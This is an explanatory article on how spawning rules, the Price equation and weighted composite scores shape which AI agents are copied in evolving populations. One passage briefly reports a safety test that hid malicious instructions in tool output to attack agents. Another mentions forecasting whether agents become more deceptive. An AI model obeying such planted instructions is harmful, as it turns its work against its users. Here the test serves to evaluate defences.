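# What selection favors when AI agents are copied according to a composite score

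## How does a score come to decide which agents are copied?

In evolutionary computation, a programmer keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores them, copies the better ones with small changes and discards the worse. The candidates used to be strings of numbers or short programs. More recently, researchers have run the same loop on AI agents, which are systems built around a language model that work through a task in many steps, such as finding and fixing a bug in a large codebase. The operator gives each agent a score, often a composite score that combines several measures into one number, usually as a weighted sum. A spawning rule then uses the scores to decide how many copies to make and how many agents to remove, and the loop starts again.

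Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) ran a loop of this kind on coding agents in *Group-Evolving Agents*. They multiplied each agent's success rate by the square root of its novelty, which measures how much the set of tasks it solves differs from the sets its nearest neighbors solve. The two agents with the highest products became the parents of two new ones. After 30 rounds, the best agent solved 71.0% of SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software-repair tasks, up from 20.0% at the start. Part of that rise probably came from switching to a stronger language model for the last ten rounds. A fairer comparison is with the method from *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which reached 56.7% with the same models and about as many agents.

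So the loop can raise scores. Whether it also spreads the agents that most benefit the whole system depends on what a copy inherits, the spawning rule, and what the score measures.

### What a copy inherits

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as a pair, A = (θ, Σ). Here θ is the language model's parameters, the numbers set during training. Σ is the scaffold around the model, which consists of a prompt with standing instructions, a memory, a set of tools, and the control code that connects them. An agent also holds plans and notes while it works on a task. It normally discards these when the task ends, and the paper leaves them out of the agent's lasting configuration.

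A copy could inherit all of the model θ and the scaffold Σ. Most designers hold the model fixed, since retraining it costs far more than editing text or code, and let only some of the scaffold vary. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a new agent inherits its parent's code. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), it inherits only a reworded system prompt. In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents in a simulated world spend energy to reproduce and pass on personality traits with random changes. An agent can also inherit from more than one parent. In the system of Weng and colleagues, every parent reads the code changes, logs and failures of the whole parent group before it writes its successor.

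Selection cannot change anything that is identical in every agent. If all the agents run on the same language model, selection can spread prompts or tools that work around a weakness in that model, but it cannot fix the weakness.

### The conditions for selection

In *The Units of Selection*, the biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals vary, their variations are associated with different rates of survival and reproduction, and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. He specified no mechanism of inheritance, and held that anything from molecules to ecosystems may evolve if it varies, reproduces and passes on its traits.

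Lewontin's third condition, that reproductive success be heritable, turned out to be too strict. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, describes a population in which tall individuals leave more offspring and height is heritable. Average height rises in the next generation even if everyone in that generation then reproduces equally, so the trait has to be heritable, but reproductive success does not. Lewontin had already reworded his conditions this way, as variation, heredity, and differential reproduction.

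Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies the conditions for selection to AI agents. Agents can differ in goals, knowledge and planning ability. Heredity requires only that each generation resemble the last, which holds as long as developers build new agents by copying, adapting or learning from earlier ones. Reproduction is unequal because people copy some agents more than others. In a population with a spawning rule, the operator creates this inequality on purpose. That makes the selection artificial, but Godfrey-Smith considers the distinction between artificial and natural selection theoretically unimportant.

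Heredity is the condition an operator can most easily fail to meet without noticing. Suppose ten agents have the same model, prompt and tools. Their scores will still differ, because language models choose their words partly at random. If the operator copies the three luckiest agents, the next generation will be no better than the last, even though some agents outscored others in every round.

Removing agents without copying any is a borderline case of evolution by selection. An operator who only shuts down low scorers raises the average score but never gets an agent better than the best one already there. Godfrey-Smith leans toward calling such culling part of evolution by selection, but not sufficient for it.

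### Spawning rules and the strength of selection

Take five agents with scores of 90, 70, 60, 50 and 30. Their mean is 60 and their standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 20. The operator has five places to fill, and each copy scores exactly what its parent scored. Cantú-Paz, in *Selection Intensity in Genetic Algorithms with Generation Gaps*, measures the strength of selection as the rise in the mean score divided by the standard deviation. On that measure the common rules differ a good deal, even with the same five scores:

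| Spawning rule | Average copies left by the agent at 90 | Average copies left by the agent at 30 | New mean score | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to score | 1.50 | 0.50 | 66.7 | 0.33 |
| Keep the top two | 2.50 | 0 | 80.0 | 1.00 |
| Tournaments of two | 1.80 | 0.20 | 71.2 | 0.56 |
| Tournaments of three | 2.44 | 0.04 | 76.8 | 0.84 |
| Remove below 40, refill at random | 1.25 | 0 | 67.5 | 0.38 |
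| Imitation, weak (β = 1) | 1.18 | 0.82 | 62.5 | 0.12 |
| Imitation, strong (β = 10) | 1.91 | 0.09 | 72.3 | 0.62 |

Under **proportional copying**, an agent's average number of copies is its score divided by the mean score. The strength of selection equals the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean, so it depends on where the scale starts. Adding 100 points to all five scores lowers the strength from 0.33 to 0.125, though no agent has changed. Selection also weakens as the population improves and its members become more alike, which is why Goldberg and Deb found, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, that unscaled proportional copying does not maintain a steady selection pressure.

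**Keeping the top fraction**, which biologists call truncation, uses only the order of the scores. Selection is stronger when the fraction is smaller. In a large population whose scores follow a bell curve, keeping the top half gives a strength of about 0.8, and keeping the top tenth gives about 1.75. Weng and colleagues choose parents this way. *Evolution without an Oracle* (2025) does too, but it breeds candidate solutions instead of agents. It averages several judged scores into one number and makes the top half parents.

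In a **tournament**, the operator draws a few agents at random, copies the one with the highest score, and repeats until the new population is full. Larger tournaments favor high scorers more strongly. A rule can also combine methods. *HypoEvolve* (2026), which evolves scientific hypotheses, picks parents through tournaments of two, then keeps the top scorers from the combined pool of parents and offspring.

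**Removal below a threshold** applies an absolute standard, so how strongly it selects depends on the agents' current scores. A threshold of 40 removes one of the five agents, a threshold of 65 has the same effect as keeping the top two, and a threshold of 20 removes none. *The View from Nowhere* (2026) describes a system of coding agents that applies a threshold to new agents. Each new agent attempts 10 tasks, and only those that do well enough go on to the other 50 tasks that complete their score.

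**Imitation of better-paid peers** needs no central operator. Each agent, or its user, looks at a random peer and takes over that peer's configuration with a probability that grows with the gap between their payoffs. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco, in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, use the Fermi function from physics for this:

probability of copying = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × gap))

The number β sets the strength of selection. At β = 0, the probability of copying is one half whatever the gap in scores, so the population changes by chance alone, which is called drift. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the agent at 30 copies the agent at 90 with a probability of 65% when β = 1 and 99.8% when β = 10. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) set β to 1 for 512 simulated users, who copied a peer's choice of model and general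 attitude but not its exact strategy.

The choice of which agents to remove can also make selection stronger than the operator intended. Goldberg and Deb analyzed a scheme that adds one new individual at a time and deletes the current worst to make room. Even when parents are chosen at random, the best type's share of the population at first grows by a factor of at least 2.7 over as many births as there are individuals in the population, whereas tournaments of two at most double it. Cantú-Paz notes that the choice of parents and the choice of survivors are independent sources of selection, and their effects add up.

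These differences compound over generations. Goldberg and Deb calculated how long the best type takes to fill all but one place in a population if copying is exact. For 256 individuals, their formulas give about 10 generations with tournaments of two, about 5 with tournaments of four, and about 1,400 with proportional copying when scores are spread evenly from zero to the maximum. But strong selection removes the differences between individuals early, and Cantú-Paz warns that a population may then settle before it has found a satisfactory solution.

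### Score, copies and contribution

The phrase "the best agents" can refer to at least three different quantities. The score is what the operator measures. Reproductive success, written w, is the number of copies an agent leaves in the next generation, including itself if it survives. Contribution, written C, is the difference an agent's presence makes to the outcome the operator wants.

The five agents above show that the same score can give different values of w. The agent at 60 leaves one copy on average under proportional copying, none if the operator keeps the top two, and 1.25 if the operator removes everyone below 40. Some spawning rules also use information besides the score. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes a system of agents that write mathematical proofs, in which an agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional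 to its score divided by one plus the number of its children. An agent that scores 80 and has three children gets a weight of 20, so it is less likely to be chosen than a childless agent that scores 30. The divisor keeps one lineage, an agent with all its descendants, from taking over.

An agent's contribution is less closely tied to its score than w is. For example, a team of coding agents might have a composite score made of tasks closed (weight 0.4), speed, low cost and peer ratings (0.2 each), all on a scale of 0 to 100. One agent closes many easy tasks and gets 90 for tasks, 90 for speed, 80 for low cost and 60 from its peers, for a score of 82. Another spends most of its time checking the others' code and gets 30, 50, 60 and 90, for a score of 52. To measure their contributions, the operator runs the team without each of them in turn. The full team delivers 40 working features a week.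 Without the fast closer, the others pick up the easy tasks and the team delivers 38, so the fast closer's contribution is 2. Without the checker, faults get through and the team delivers 30, so the checker's contribution is 10. A rule that removes agents scoring below 60 and replaces them with copies of the rest would keep the fast closer and delete the checker.

The numbers are invented, and in many teams scores will match contributions much more closely than this. But a spawning rule does nothing to ensure that they match. It copies agents according to their scores, so an agent's contribution affects the result only as far as it affects the score.

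Some designers try to build contribution into the score. In *Evolving Ensemble of Agents*, Yu and Yang (2026) had pairs of agents improve the same code from the same starting material, and raised the rating of whichever produced the better result. Higher-rated agents then got more of the work. Since both agents start from the same point, any difference in their results reflects their instructions and skills, apart from luck. Yu and Yang also took the best-rated agent from each finished run, froze it, and had it restart the search from the beginning. In one of two attempts, it stalled at a larger error than either run with the original, unevolved agent. Their explanation is that the frozen agent had become suited to late refinement and no longer had the strategies for early exploration. Two attempts are limited evidence, but if the explanation is right, an agent's contribution depends on the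 stage of the work, and a rating earned at one stage can be a poor guide at another.

*Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators* (2026) models agents that earn their scores in contests against current members of the population, so a strategy's score changes as its rivals change. If the contests are zero-sum, the average score stays constant however well the agents play. The model therefore includes a fixed panel of opponents, exempt from selection, to measure whether the agents are improving.

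### Selection and learning

A population can also change because its members learn. Suppose half of ten coding agents run the tests before they submit their work. That share rises to 100% if the other five pick up the habit from feedback, but also if the operator deletes those five and copies the rest. Someone who sees only the averages cannot tell whether learning or copying caused the rise.

Ren and colleagues describe learning within one agent as a lasting update to its configuration, driven by signals from its own activity. Selection changes which configurations are present in the population, and it works even on agents that have no feedback and no memory, as in the market of Pilgrim and colleagues. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction for the models themselves. It treats a single model's training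 run as development, like the growth of an animal, while selection acts on trained models, which developers copy, modify or abandon.

Many current systems combine selection with learning. In the system of Weng and colleagues, the operator selects a parent, which then studies its failures and rewrites its code to produce a child. This rewriting is closer to learning than to selection. A trait can therefore spread because agents that have it are copied more often, or because parents keep writing it into their children regardless of score.

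## How does the Price equation show which traits will spread?

The average of a trait can change because some agents are copied more than others, or because the copies differ from the originals. George Price separated these two sources of change exactly in *Selection and Covariance* (1970).

The Price equation works for any trait that an operator can express as a number, such as the length of an agent's prompt, the share of tasks on which it runs the tests, or how often it helps other agents. The trait does not have to be part of the score, and the equation works with any spawning rule.

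### From the definition of a mean to two terms

The equation uses covariance, which measures whether two quantities tend to be high in the same agents. The covariance of copies and a trait is the average, over all agents, of the product of two differences: the agent's number of copies minus the average number, and its trait value minus the average trait value. The covariance is positive if agents with more of the trait tend to leave more copies, negative if they tend to leave fewer, and zero if the two have no straight-line relation. Averaging the products w × z and then subtracting the product of the two averages gives the same number more quickly.

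Now take N agents. Each has a trait value z and leaves w copies, itself included if it survives. Write E[ ] for an average over the N parents. The mean trait value today is the sum of the z values divided by N:

mean z = E[z]

The next generation contains as many agents as there are copies, which is N × mean w. An agent's copies may differ from it, so write Δz for the average difference between its copies and itself. Its copies then have an average trait value of z + Δz, and together they add w × (z + Δz) to the next generation's total. Dividing the total by the number of new agents gives the new mean:

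new mean z = E[w × (z + Δz)] / mean w = E[w × z] / mean w + E[w × Δz] / mean w

Subtract the old mean, and put it over the same denominator by writing it as (mean w × mean z) / mean w:

change in mean z = (E[w × z] − mean w × mean z) / mean w + E[w × Δz] / mean w

The part in brackets is the covariance of w and z, so:

**change in mean z = Cov(w, z) / mean w + E[w × Δz] / mean w**

The Price equation splits the change in a trait's average into two terms. The selection term is the change that comes from some agents leaving more copies than others. The transmission term is the change that comes from copies differing from their parents. It weights each difference by the number of copies, so a difference shared by all ten of an agent's copies counts ten times as much as the same difference in another agent's only copy.

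The derivation needs only a record that assigns every new agent to a parent. It assumes nothing about how agents work or why some leave more copies. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives the equation in the same way but measures w relative to its average, so mean w is 1 and dividing by it is unnecessary.

### Four agents

Suppose four coding agents leave 3, 2, 2 and 1 copies. The second and fourth check their own work before submitting it (z = 1), and the other two do not (z = 0).

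| Agent | Checks its work (z) | Copies (w) | w × z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Second | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Third | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Fourth | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 |

The covariance is 0.75 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.25. Dividing this by the mean number of copies, 2, gives a selection term of −0.125. If every copy behaves like its parent, the share of checkers falls from 0.5 to 0.375, which matches the count of three checkers among the eight new agents.

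Suppose one of the second agent's two copies loses the habit, perhaps because a rewrite of the prompt dropped the instruction. The average difference between the second agent and its copies is −0.5, so w × Δz is 2 × −0.5 = −1. For the other three agents, w × Δz is zero. The average over the four parents is −0.25, and dividing by 2 gives a transmission term of −0.125. The share of checkers is now 0.25, or two agents in eight. Selection and faulty copying each account for half of the fall in that share.

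The equation also covers populations in which nothing reproduces, such as a set of AI agents whose operator only deletes low scorers. Mann (2025), in *The Price Equation Since Price*, uses the example of a shopper who picks the best of three apples, with qualities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The mean quality rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so the selection term is +0.4. If the shopper also bruises the apples, lowering the quality of each by 0.05, the transmission term is −0.05 and the total change is +0.35.

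The two terms can cancel completely. Suppose the trait is the score itself in the earlier case of ten identical agents whose scores differ only by luck. If the mean is 60 and the three luckiest agents average 70, copying only those three gives a selection term of +10. Their copies are no more likely to be lucky than any other agent, so they average about 60, and the transmission term is about −10. Queller (2017), in *Fundamental Theorems of Evolution*, includes this regression toward the mean among the possible effects in the second term. An operator who compares only the chosen parents with the average of all ten agents would report a 10-point gain that does not appear in the next generation.

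The trait can also be an agent's contribution, C. Selection raises the average contribution only if agents that contribute more leave more copies, that is, if Cov(w, C) is positive. In the earlier team, the fast closer contributed 2 features a week and the checker 10. If the closer leaves two copies and the checker none, the selection term for this pair is −4, which lowers their average contribution from 6 to 2. Even if copying is perfect, the transmission term is probably not zero, because two closers compete for the same easy tasks and each may contribute less than the original did.

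### Slope and variance

The covariance of w and z equals the slope of the best-fitting straight line through a plot of w against z, multiplied by the variance of z, which measures how much the agents differ in the trait. Among the four agents, checkers leave 1.5 copies on average and the others 2.5, so the slope is −1. The variance of a yes-or-no trait with share p is p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 here. Multiplying the slope by the variance gives a covariance of −0.25.

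Selection therefore does not change the average value of a trait if the slope is zero or if all agents are alike in that trait. A trait also spreads slowly while it is rare. Suppose a habit gives each holder one extra copy, in a population where agents leave two copies on average. One round of copying raises the habit's share by 12.5 percentage points if half the agents have it, but by only about half a point if one in a hundred does.

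Price recommended using the slope to test hypotheses. Someone with a theory about why deer shed their antlers, or why dolphins play, should picture the plot and ask whether the line would slope under the theory's assumptions. If it would not, the theory is probably wrong. Forecasts about agents can be tested the same way. Someone who expects a population to become more deceptive, for example, should be able to explain why more deceptive agents would leave more copies under the spawning rule in use, or why copying would make agents more deceptive.

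Covariance alone combines the slope and the variance in one number. This may be what came to bother Price. According to *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory* (2023), he wrote to the biologist W. D. Hamilton in August 1973 that the equation was less useful than he had thought, because it did not distinguish selection pressure from properties of the population. An operator who records the slope and the variance separately can tell whether a small selection term reflects weak selection or a lack of differences to select among.

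### What an operator has to log

To measure both terms, an operator needs to know every agent's parent and the trait values of all parents and new agents, measured in the same way. The parents include agents that the spawning rule deletes without copying, so an operator who profiles only the survivors cannot calculate the selection term.

An agent that survives a round counts as one of its own copies, so the log should list it as its own parent. The transmission term depends on when the operator measures the new agents. If the operator measures them before they start work, the term includes only changes made in copying, which range from random errors to deliberate rewriting. If the operator waits until the end of the round, the term also includes whatever the agents have learned.

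The Price equation can handle agents with several parents if the operator counts a fraction of each child toward each parent. Gardner handles sexual reproduction this way, by counting successful sperm and egg cells, each of which has one parent, instead of whole offspring. Agents that a programmer writes from scratch have no parent, so the equation needs a third term, which Kerr and Godfrey-Smith worked out, as LaGatta (2022) notes in *The Mathematics of Evolution*. For a trait with no natural numerical scale, such as which language model an agent runs on, the usual workaround, which Mann describes, is to define a separate yes-or-no trait for each option.

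The two terms must add up to the observed change. If they do not, the log is incomplete or someone measured the trait inconsistently.

Even with a complete log, the selection term includes chance because, as Queller points out, the covariance includes drift. With four agents, the checkers' shortfall of one copy could easily be bad luck. To remove drift, Gardner replaces each agent's actual number of copies with the number expected over all possible outcomes. A biologist can rarely calculate that number, but an operator often can, because the scores and the spawning rule determine it. Under proportional copying, for example, an agent with 1.5 times the mean score has an expected 1.5 copies, and any difference from that number is drift. Luck can still affect the scores themselves, so the operator also needs repeated tests or a neutral control.

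Mirmomeni, Punch and Adami (2014), in *Is information a selectable trait?*, kept a full log of 14,000 generations in Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves with random errors and compete for processor time. Programs that perform certain logical operations get more processor time. The trait was the amount of information in a program's code. To estimate it, the researchers tried every possible instruction at each of a program's 100 positions and counted how many did no harm. A position where almost any change is harmful holds a lot of information. This took 2,600 tests per program and more than 10 billion in one run. The researchers kept the population to 400 programs so that they could track every lineage.

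On average, the selection term for information was positive because programs with more information left more offspring, and the transmission term was negative because most copying errors destroyed some information. At equilibrium the two terms cancel, so the average stays constant even though selection is strong. Mirmomeni and colleagues therefore use the distance between the terms to measure selection. Similarly, if the average for some habit stays constant among agents, nothing may be affecting the habit, or selection may be restoring what rewriting removes. In the second case, the habit would decline as soon as the operator stopped selecting.

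For comparison, the researchers followed a trait that could not affect reproduction, the difference in frequency between two instructions that do nothing. The two terms for this trait did not differ from each other or from zero. In a separate run, in which program length could change, the gap between the terms for length was small. The population first moved toward shorter programs and later, at times, toward longer ones, so averaging over the whole run hid some of the selection. An operator should therefore calculate the terms for each round before averaging them.

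### Other uses of the equation

Price first wrote the equation for the frequency of a gene, but he meant it to apply far beyond genetics. In one of his examples, a student's chance of passing a university course depends on IQ, and the covariance term gives the difference in mean IQ between those who enter the course and those who complete it. If the course itself changes IQs, the difference also includes the equation's second term. Alan Robertson's 1966 work on dairy cattle had anticipated the covariance part. In 1972 Price extended the mathematics to populations divided into groups, with selection both between and within groups.

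In *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem*, Altenberg (1995) applied the Price equation to genetic algorithms, programs that evolve solutions encoded as strings. The standard explanation of their success was John Holland's schema theorem. A schema is a pattern shared by many strings, such as a 1 in the third place and a 0 in the fifth. According to the theorem, patterns with above-average reproductive success become more common, especially if they are short. Altenberg derived the theorem from the Price equation by setting the trait value z to 1 for strings with the pattern and 0 for the rest. He argued that the schema theorem gives no information about how well an algorithm searches.

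His counterexample is a problem with one excellent string, the needle, among countless equally poor ones, the hay. Once the population contains the needle, selection makes its patterns more common. But when the algorithm combines the needle with other strings, it most likely produces more hay, so the search gets no better at finding good strings.

To measure the search itself, Altenberg redefined the trait z as 1 for every string whose reproductive success exceeds some threshold. He then asked what would make the share of such strings grow faster than random search could produce them. Either parents must on average produce more strings above the threshold than random search does, or the parents that reproduce most must also produce more of these strings. Likewise, in a population of agents, the spread of an existing good configuration is no evidence that the loop will find a better one.

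Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, extends the equation from populations to learning algorithms. He writes a single step of learning as

change in parameters = M × f + b + noise

Here f, the force, is the slope of performance against each parameter. M, the metric, determines how far a given force moves each parameter. In an evolving population, M is the table of the traits' variances and covariances, and M × f is the selection term. The bias b includes the transmission term and methods such as momentum, which keeps an algorithm moving in the direction of its earlier steps. Frank writes natural selection, Bayesian updating and the usual methods for training neural networks in this form. The Price equation also applies to reinforcement learning of language models, with sampled answers in place of agents.

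Frank describes his law as a mathematical structure and explicitly not an empirical hypothesis, so it cannot show that one algorithm will outperform another. It does explain why selection and learning can look alike. A population that replaces its members can change in exactly the same way as a single system that adjusts its parameters.

### Is the equation empty?

Because the derivation uses only the definition of a mean and some algebra, the equation holds for any complete set of records, even invented ones, and no experiment could contradict it. The theorist Matthijs van Veelen has made this objection for two decades. Gardner reports that van Veelen and colleagues compared the equation to a footballer who, when asked how his team will win, answers "by scoring more goals than the other team".

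Mirmomeni and colleagues reply that the equation stops being a tautology once researchers measure its two sides separately, but their argument is not convincing. In their plot, the points for information lay just below the line of equality, and they argue that a tautology would have put every point on the line. That would be true only if the records were exact, so the gap probably comes from the way they matched overlapping generations or from some other approximation. They suspect that the small population caused it. Their experiment does establish the size of each term, which nobody could have derived from the equation.

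Gardner grants that the Price equation predicts nothing and defends it as a definition. He notes that a child learning football needs to be told exactly this, that a team wins "by scoring more goals". In his view, the covariance defines selection for any population, which no model of a particular mechanism can do.

But the definition is partly a matter of choice. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* (2022) uses another exact split, in which the first term is the covariance of relative reproductive success with the trait of the *copies*, and the second is the unweighted average difference between copies and parents. In the four-agent example, if the fourth agent's only copy loses the habit instead of one of the second agent's, the share of checkers still falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Price's version assigns −0.125 to each term, while the other assigns 0 to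 the first and −0.25 to the second. Both versions add up to the full change of −0.25, so whether selection caused half of the loss depends on which split is used.

Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, points out that one can write many Price-like equations for the same data, and that they can include too few or too many terms, just as a statistical model can. Suppose three agents check none, half and all of their tasks, and leave 1, 4 and 1 copies. The covariance between checking and copies is zero and the mean share of tasks checked does not change, although selection strongly favors checking half. As Gardner insists, the equation does not assume a straight-line relation, and it gives the change in the mean correctly. But it would be wrong to conclude from the zero that there is no selection on checking. Mann's remedy is to apply the equation to a second trait,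 the squared distance from the mean. Its average falls by half in this example, which reveals the selection that the first calculation missed.

### From bookkeeping to forecasts

As Rice (2008) explains in *A stochastic version of the Price equation*, the equation is exact only after the copying has happened, because it requires the actual number of copies each agent left and the traits of those copies. To forecast which traits will spread, one has to use the expected numbers of copies instead and predict how the copies will differ from their parents.

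Queller thinks the Price equation is properly used as an identity from which more specific results can be derived by adding assumptions. The breeder's equation, for example, predicts the change in a trait by multiplying the selected parents' advantage by the trait's heritability, the share of its variation that parents pass on. If the selected parents score 20 points above the mean and heritability is 0.3, the next generation should score 6 points higher. Unlike the identity, this prediction can be wrong, because it assumes, among other things, that the trait accounts for the whole connection between what parents pass on and how much they reproduce.

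Frank (2025) distinguishes between working backward and working forward. A biologist usually observes two generations and infers what drove the change, while an algorithm starts with the present state and a known rule and computes the next state. An operator of a population of agents can work forward, at least for the selection term. Given the scores, the spawning rule and a log of the agents' traits, the operator can calculate the expected selection term for every logged trait before making or deleting any agents. The transmission term takes more work, since the operator must make trial copies and see how they turn out. So van Veelen's objection has less force here than in a wild population, though the forecast comes from the spawning rule and the trial copies rather than from the Price equation itself.

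Such a forecast covers one round. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (2020) points out that the covariances may be different in the next generation, and the equation cannot predict them. In Queller's sex ratio example, mothers who produce more sons have more descendants when females are in excess, but that advantage shrinks as sons become more common. Something similar could happen to the checkers. As they disappear, more faults get through, and if the composite score includes peer ratings, the few checkers left may begin to earn higher ones. The slope that was −1 in the first round could then turn positive, whereas an operator who had extended the first forecast over ten rounds would have predicted the checkers' extinction.

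### Covariance without cause

A trait can have a positive selection term even if it doesn't help any agent leave copies. Suppose four of eight agents have a better debugging tool and leave three copies each, while the other four leave one each. Three of the agents with the tool write long status reports, and so does one of the agents without it. Ten of the sixteen agents in the next generation write long reports. Their share rises from 0.5 to 0.625, and the selection term is +0.125.

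Writing long reports did not affect how many copies an agent left. Every agent with the tool left three copies, including the one that did not write long reports, and every agent without the tool left one. If the operator had told every agent to write long reports, none would have left more copies.

Mirmomeni and colleagues acknowledge that covariance does not establish cause: the trait may affect reproduction, reproduction may affect the trait, or something else may affect both. They still conclude that information causes success in Avida, because they find it hard to imagine how success could add information to a program or how a third factor could produce both. That may well be right, but their argument is based on what information is and does not draw on the Price equation.

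Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, agrees that the split is purely descriptive until someone adds assumptions about what would happen if one factor changed and the others stayed fixed. Operators can often test such assumptions directly. They can add the instruction to write long reports to randomly chosen agents, remove it from the rest, and compare how many copies each group leaves over many rounds. In this example, the groups would differ only by chance. Long reports would still spread in the original population as long as copies inherited the instruction together with the tool. If the operator began to combine prompts and tools from different parents, that association would weaken and long reports would spread more slowly.

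## What does a weighted sum of measures actually reward?

Let the composite score S be the usual weighted sum, with measures m_k and weights a_k. Suppose that copies rise linearly with the score, so that w = c + d × S, with the same c and d for every agent. The covariance of copies with any trait z then splits up by measure:

**Cov(w, z) = d × [a_1 Cov(m_1, z) + a_2 Cov(m_2, z) + …]**

Dividing the covariance between w and the trait by mean w gives the selection term of the Price equation. Each measure shifts the trait in proportion to its weight times its covariance with the trait, and the operator chooses only the weight.

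The trait can be contribution, which in the earlier team was 2 features a week for the fast closer and 10 for the checker. The fast closer still beat the checker on every measure except peer ratings. Across this pair, the covariance of contribution with tasks is −120, with speed −80, with low cost −40 and with peer ratings +60. The weighted sum of these covariances, with weights of 0.4 for tasks and 0.2 for each of the others, is −60. The mean score is 67, so one round of proportional copying lowers the average contribution by 60/67, or about 0.9 features a week. If the other three measures kept the same relative weights, peer ratings would need a weight of 0.6 to give the two agents equal scores.

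Copying agents in proportion to their scores satisfies the linear assumption exactly. Copying only the top-scoring fraction does not, but the selection term is still proportional to the same sum if scores and traits have a joint normal distribution.

### Written weights and effective weights

Suppose an operator scores agents on test results and a reviewer's rating, with equal weights. The two measures are independent, and their standard deviations are 2 points for test results and 20 for ratings. The variances are 4 and 400, so the rating supplies 400/404, or about 99%, of the variance in the score. Each measure's share of that variance is its effective weight, which is about 1% for the tests and 99% for the rating. If the operator keeps the top half of a large population, the agents selected for copying exceed the average by about 16 points on the rating but only 0.16 points on the tests.

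The same thing happens in the composite indicators that governments use to compare countries. In *Ratings and rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013) measured a variable's importance by how much of the indicator's variance it accounts for. The stated weights hardly ever matched this measure, because the variables differ in variance and are correlated with each other.

The usual remedy is to standardize each measure by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. In the example, each measure would then supply half of the variance. Putting all measures on a scale from 0 to 1 is not enough, because some can still vary more than others. *MOAE* (Jiang, Cai et al., 2026) tested an equal-weight sum of task performance, safety and the quality of an agent's sequence of actions, all on that scale. In a separate search on the same tasks with one of the paper's models, the candidates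 with the best task scores had an average risk of 0.499, and the safest had 0.129. Action quality varied much less, from 0.933 among the safest candidates to 0.995 among those with the best task scores. If candidates varied similarly under the sum, safety had several times as much influence on the score as action quality.

Standardization does not correct for overlap between measures. Say an operator standardizes tasks closed, lines of code merged and peer ratings and gives them equal weights. If the first two are perfectly correlated and the third is independent of them, the score is 2x + y, where x is the standardized value the first two share and y is the standardized peer rating. The first two then supply 80% of the score's variance, instead of the two thirds they would supply if all three were independent.

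Standardization also counts luck as a real difference between agents. If luck accounts for nine tenths of the variance in a measure, the measure still gets its full weight in the score, but copies inherit only a tenth of the advantage. And because the standard deviation is computed from the current population, the gain on one measure needed to offset a loss on another changes every round. When agents nearly tie on a measure, dividing by a tiny standard deviation turns trivial differences into large differences in score.

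### When all agents tie

If all agents tie on a measure, it has zero covariance with every trait, so it does not affect selection, whatever its weight. In one safety test, Jiang and colleagues hid malicious instructions in the output of the agents' tools, and no attack succeeded under any method. A spawning rule that gave nine tenths of its weight to resisting those attacks would have ranked the agents entirely by the other tenth.

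Measures often approach this point gradually. Suppose test results and ratings have equal weights and both start with a standard deviation of 20. If the operator keeps the top half, the selected parents exceed the average by about 11 points on each. After some rounds, nearly every agent scores close to full marks on the tests, and the standard deviation of test results falls to 2. The selected parents now exceed the average by 16 points on the rating and almost nothing on the tests. The weights have not changed, but selection for the rating is over 40% stronger than before. Under proportional copying, selection for the rating would instead weaken slightly as the mean score rose.

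Saturation can also hide differences that matter. Agents that all pass an easy test suite may still write code of very different quality, and selection on the test results cannot favor the better ones.

### A weight or a gate?

A weighted sum lets an agent make up for a low score on one requirement with a high score on another. Suppose one agent gets 95 for features and 60 for security, and another gets 70 and 80. With equal weights, the first wins by 155 to 150. If the operator instead sets a pass-or-fail threshold of 75 for security, the first agent fails regardless of its features score.

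But a gate gives no credit for exceeding it. If two agents both pass, one that scores 70 on features and 80 on security ranks above one that scores 69 and 99. Once every agent passes, the gate no longer affects selection, and copying errors can lower security until some agents fail again. If no agent passes, none can be copied.

*Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) compared weights and gates on coding agents. A language model repeatedly rewrote an agent's scaffold, and a rule decided which versions to keep. Functionality was the share of 30 tasks on which the agent's code passed its tests, and security was the share on which the code withstood an attack.

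| Rule for keeping a new version | Functionality (%) | Security (%) | Both on the same task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evolution | 66.7 | 56.7 | 46.7 |
| Functionality only | 73.3 | 60.0 | 56.7 |
| Security only | 70.0 | 66.7 | 46.7 |
| Hard constraint | 70.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Weighted sum | 70.0 | 73.3 | 70.0 |
| Largest weighted shortfall | 76.7 | 93.3 | 76.7 |

The hard constraint, a gate, left security only 3.3 points above the starting design. Yu and colleagues explain that such a constraint acts as "a target rather than a direction".

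The rule in the last row multiplies each measure's distance from the best value found so far by a weight, then scores a version by the largest of these weighted shortfalls. A version with poor security can't make up for it with extra functionality. Unlike a gate, the rule continues to reward improvement in whichever measure has the largest weighted shortfall. The system applies the rule with several sets of weights at once and keeps a version for each set.

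These results are averages over three runs on the same tasks that guided the evolution. Each task is worth 3.3 points, so the lead over the weighted sum in the last column is two tasks. The 20-point lead in security is harder to attribute to chance. An operator who needs a guaranteed minimum could also use both methods, with a gate at the minimum and a weight for improvement above it.

### The breeders' mathematics

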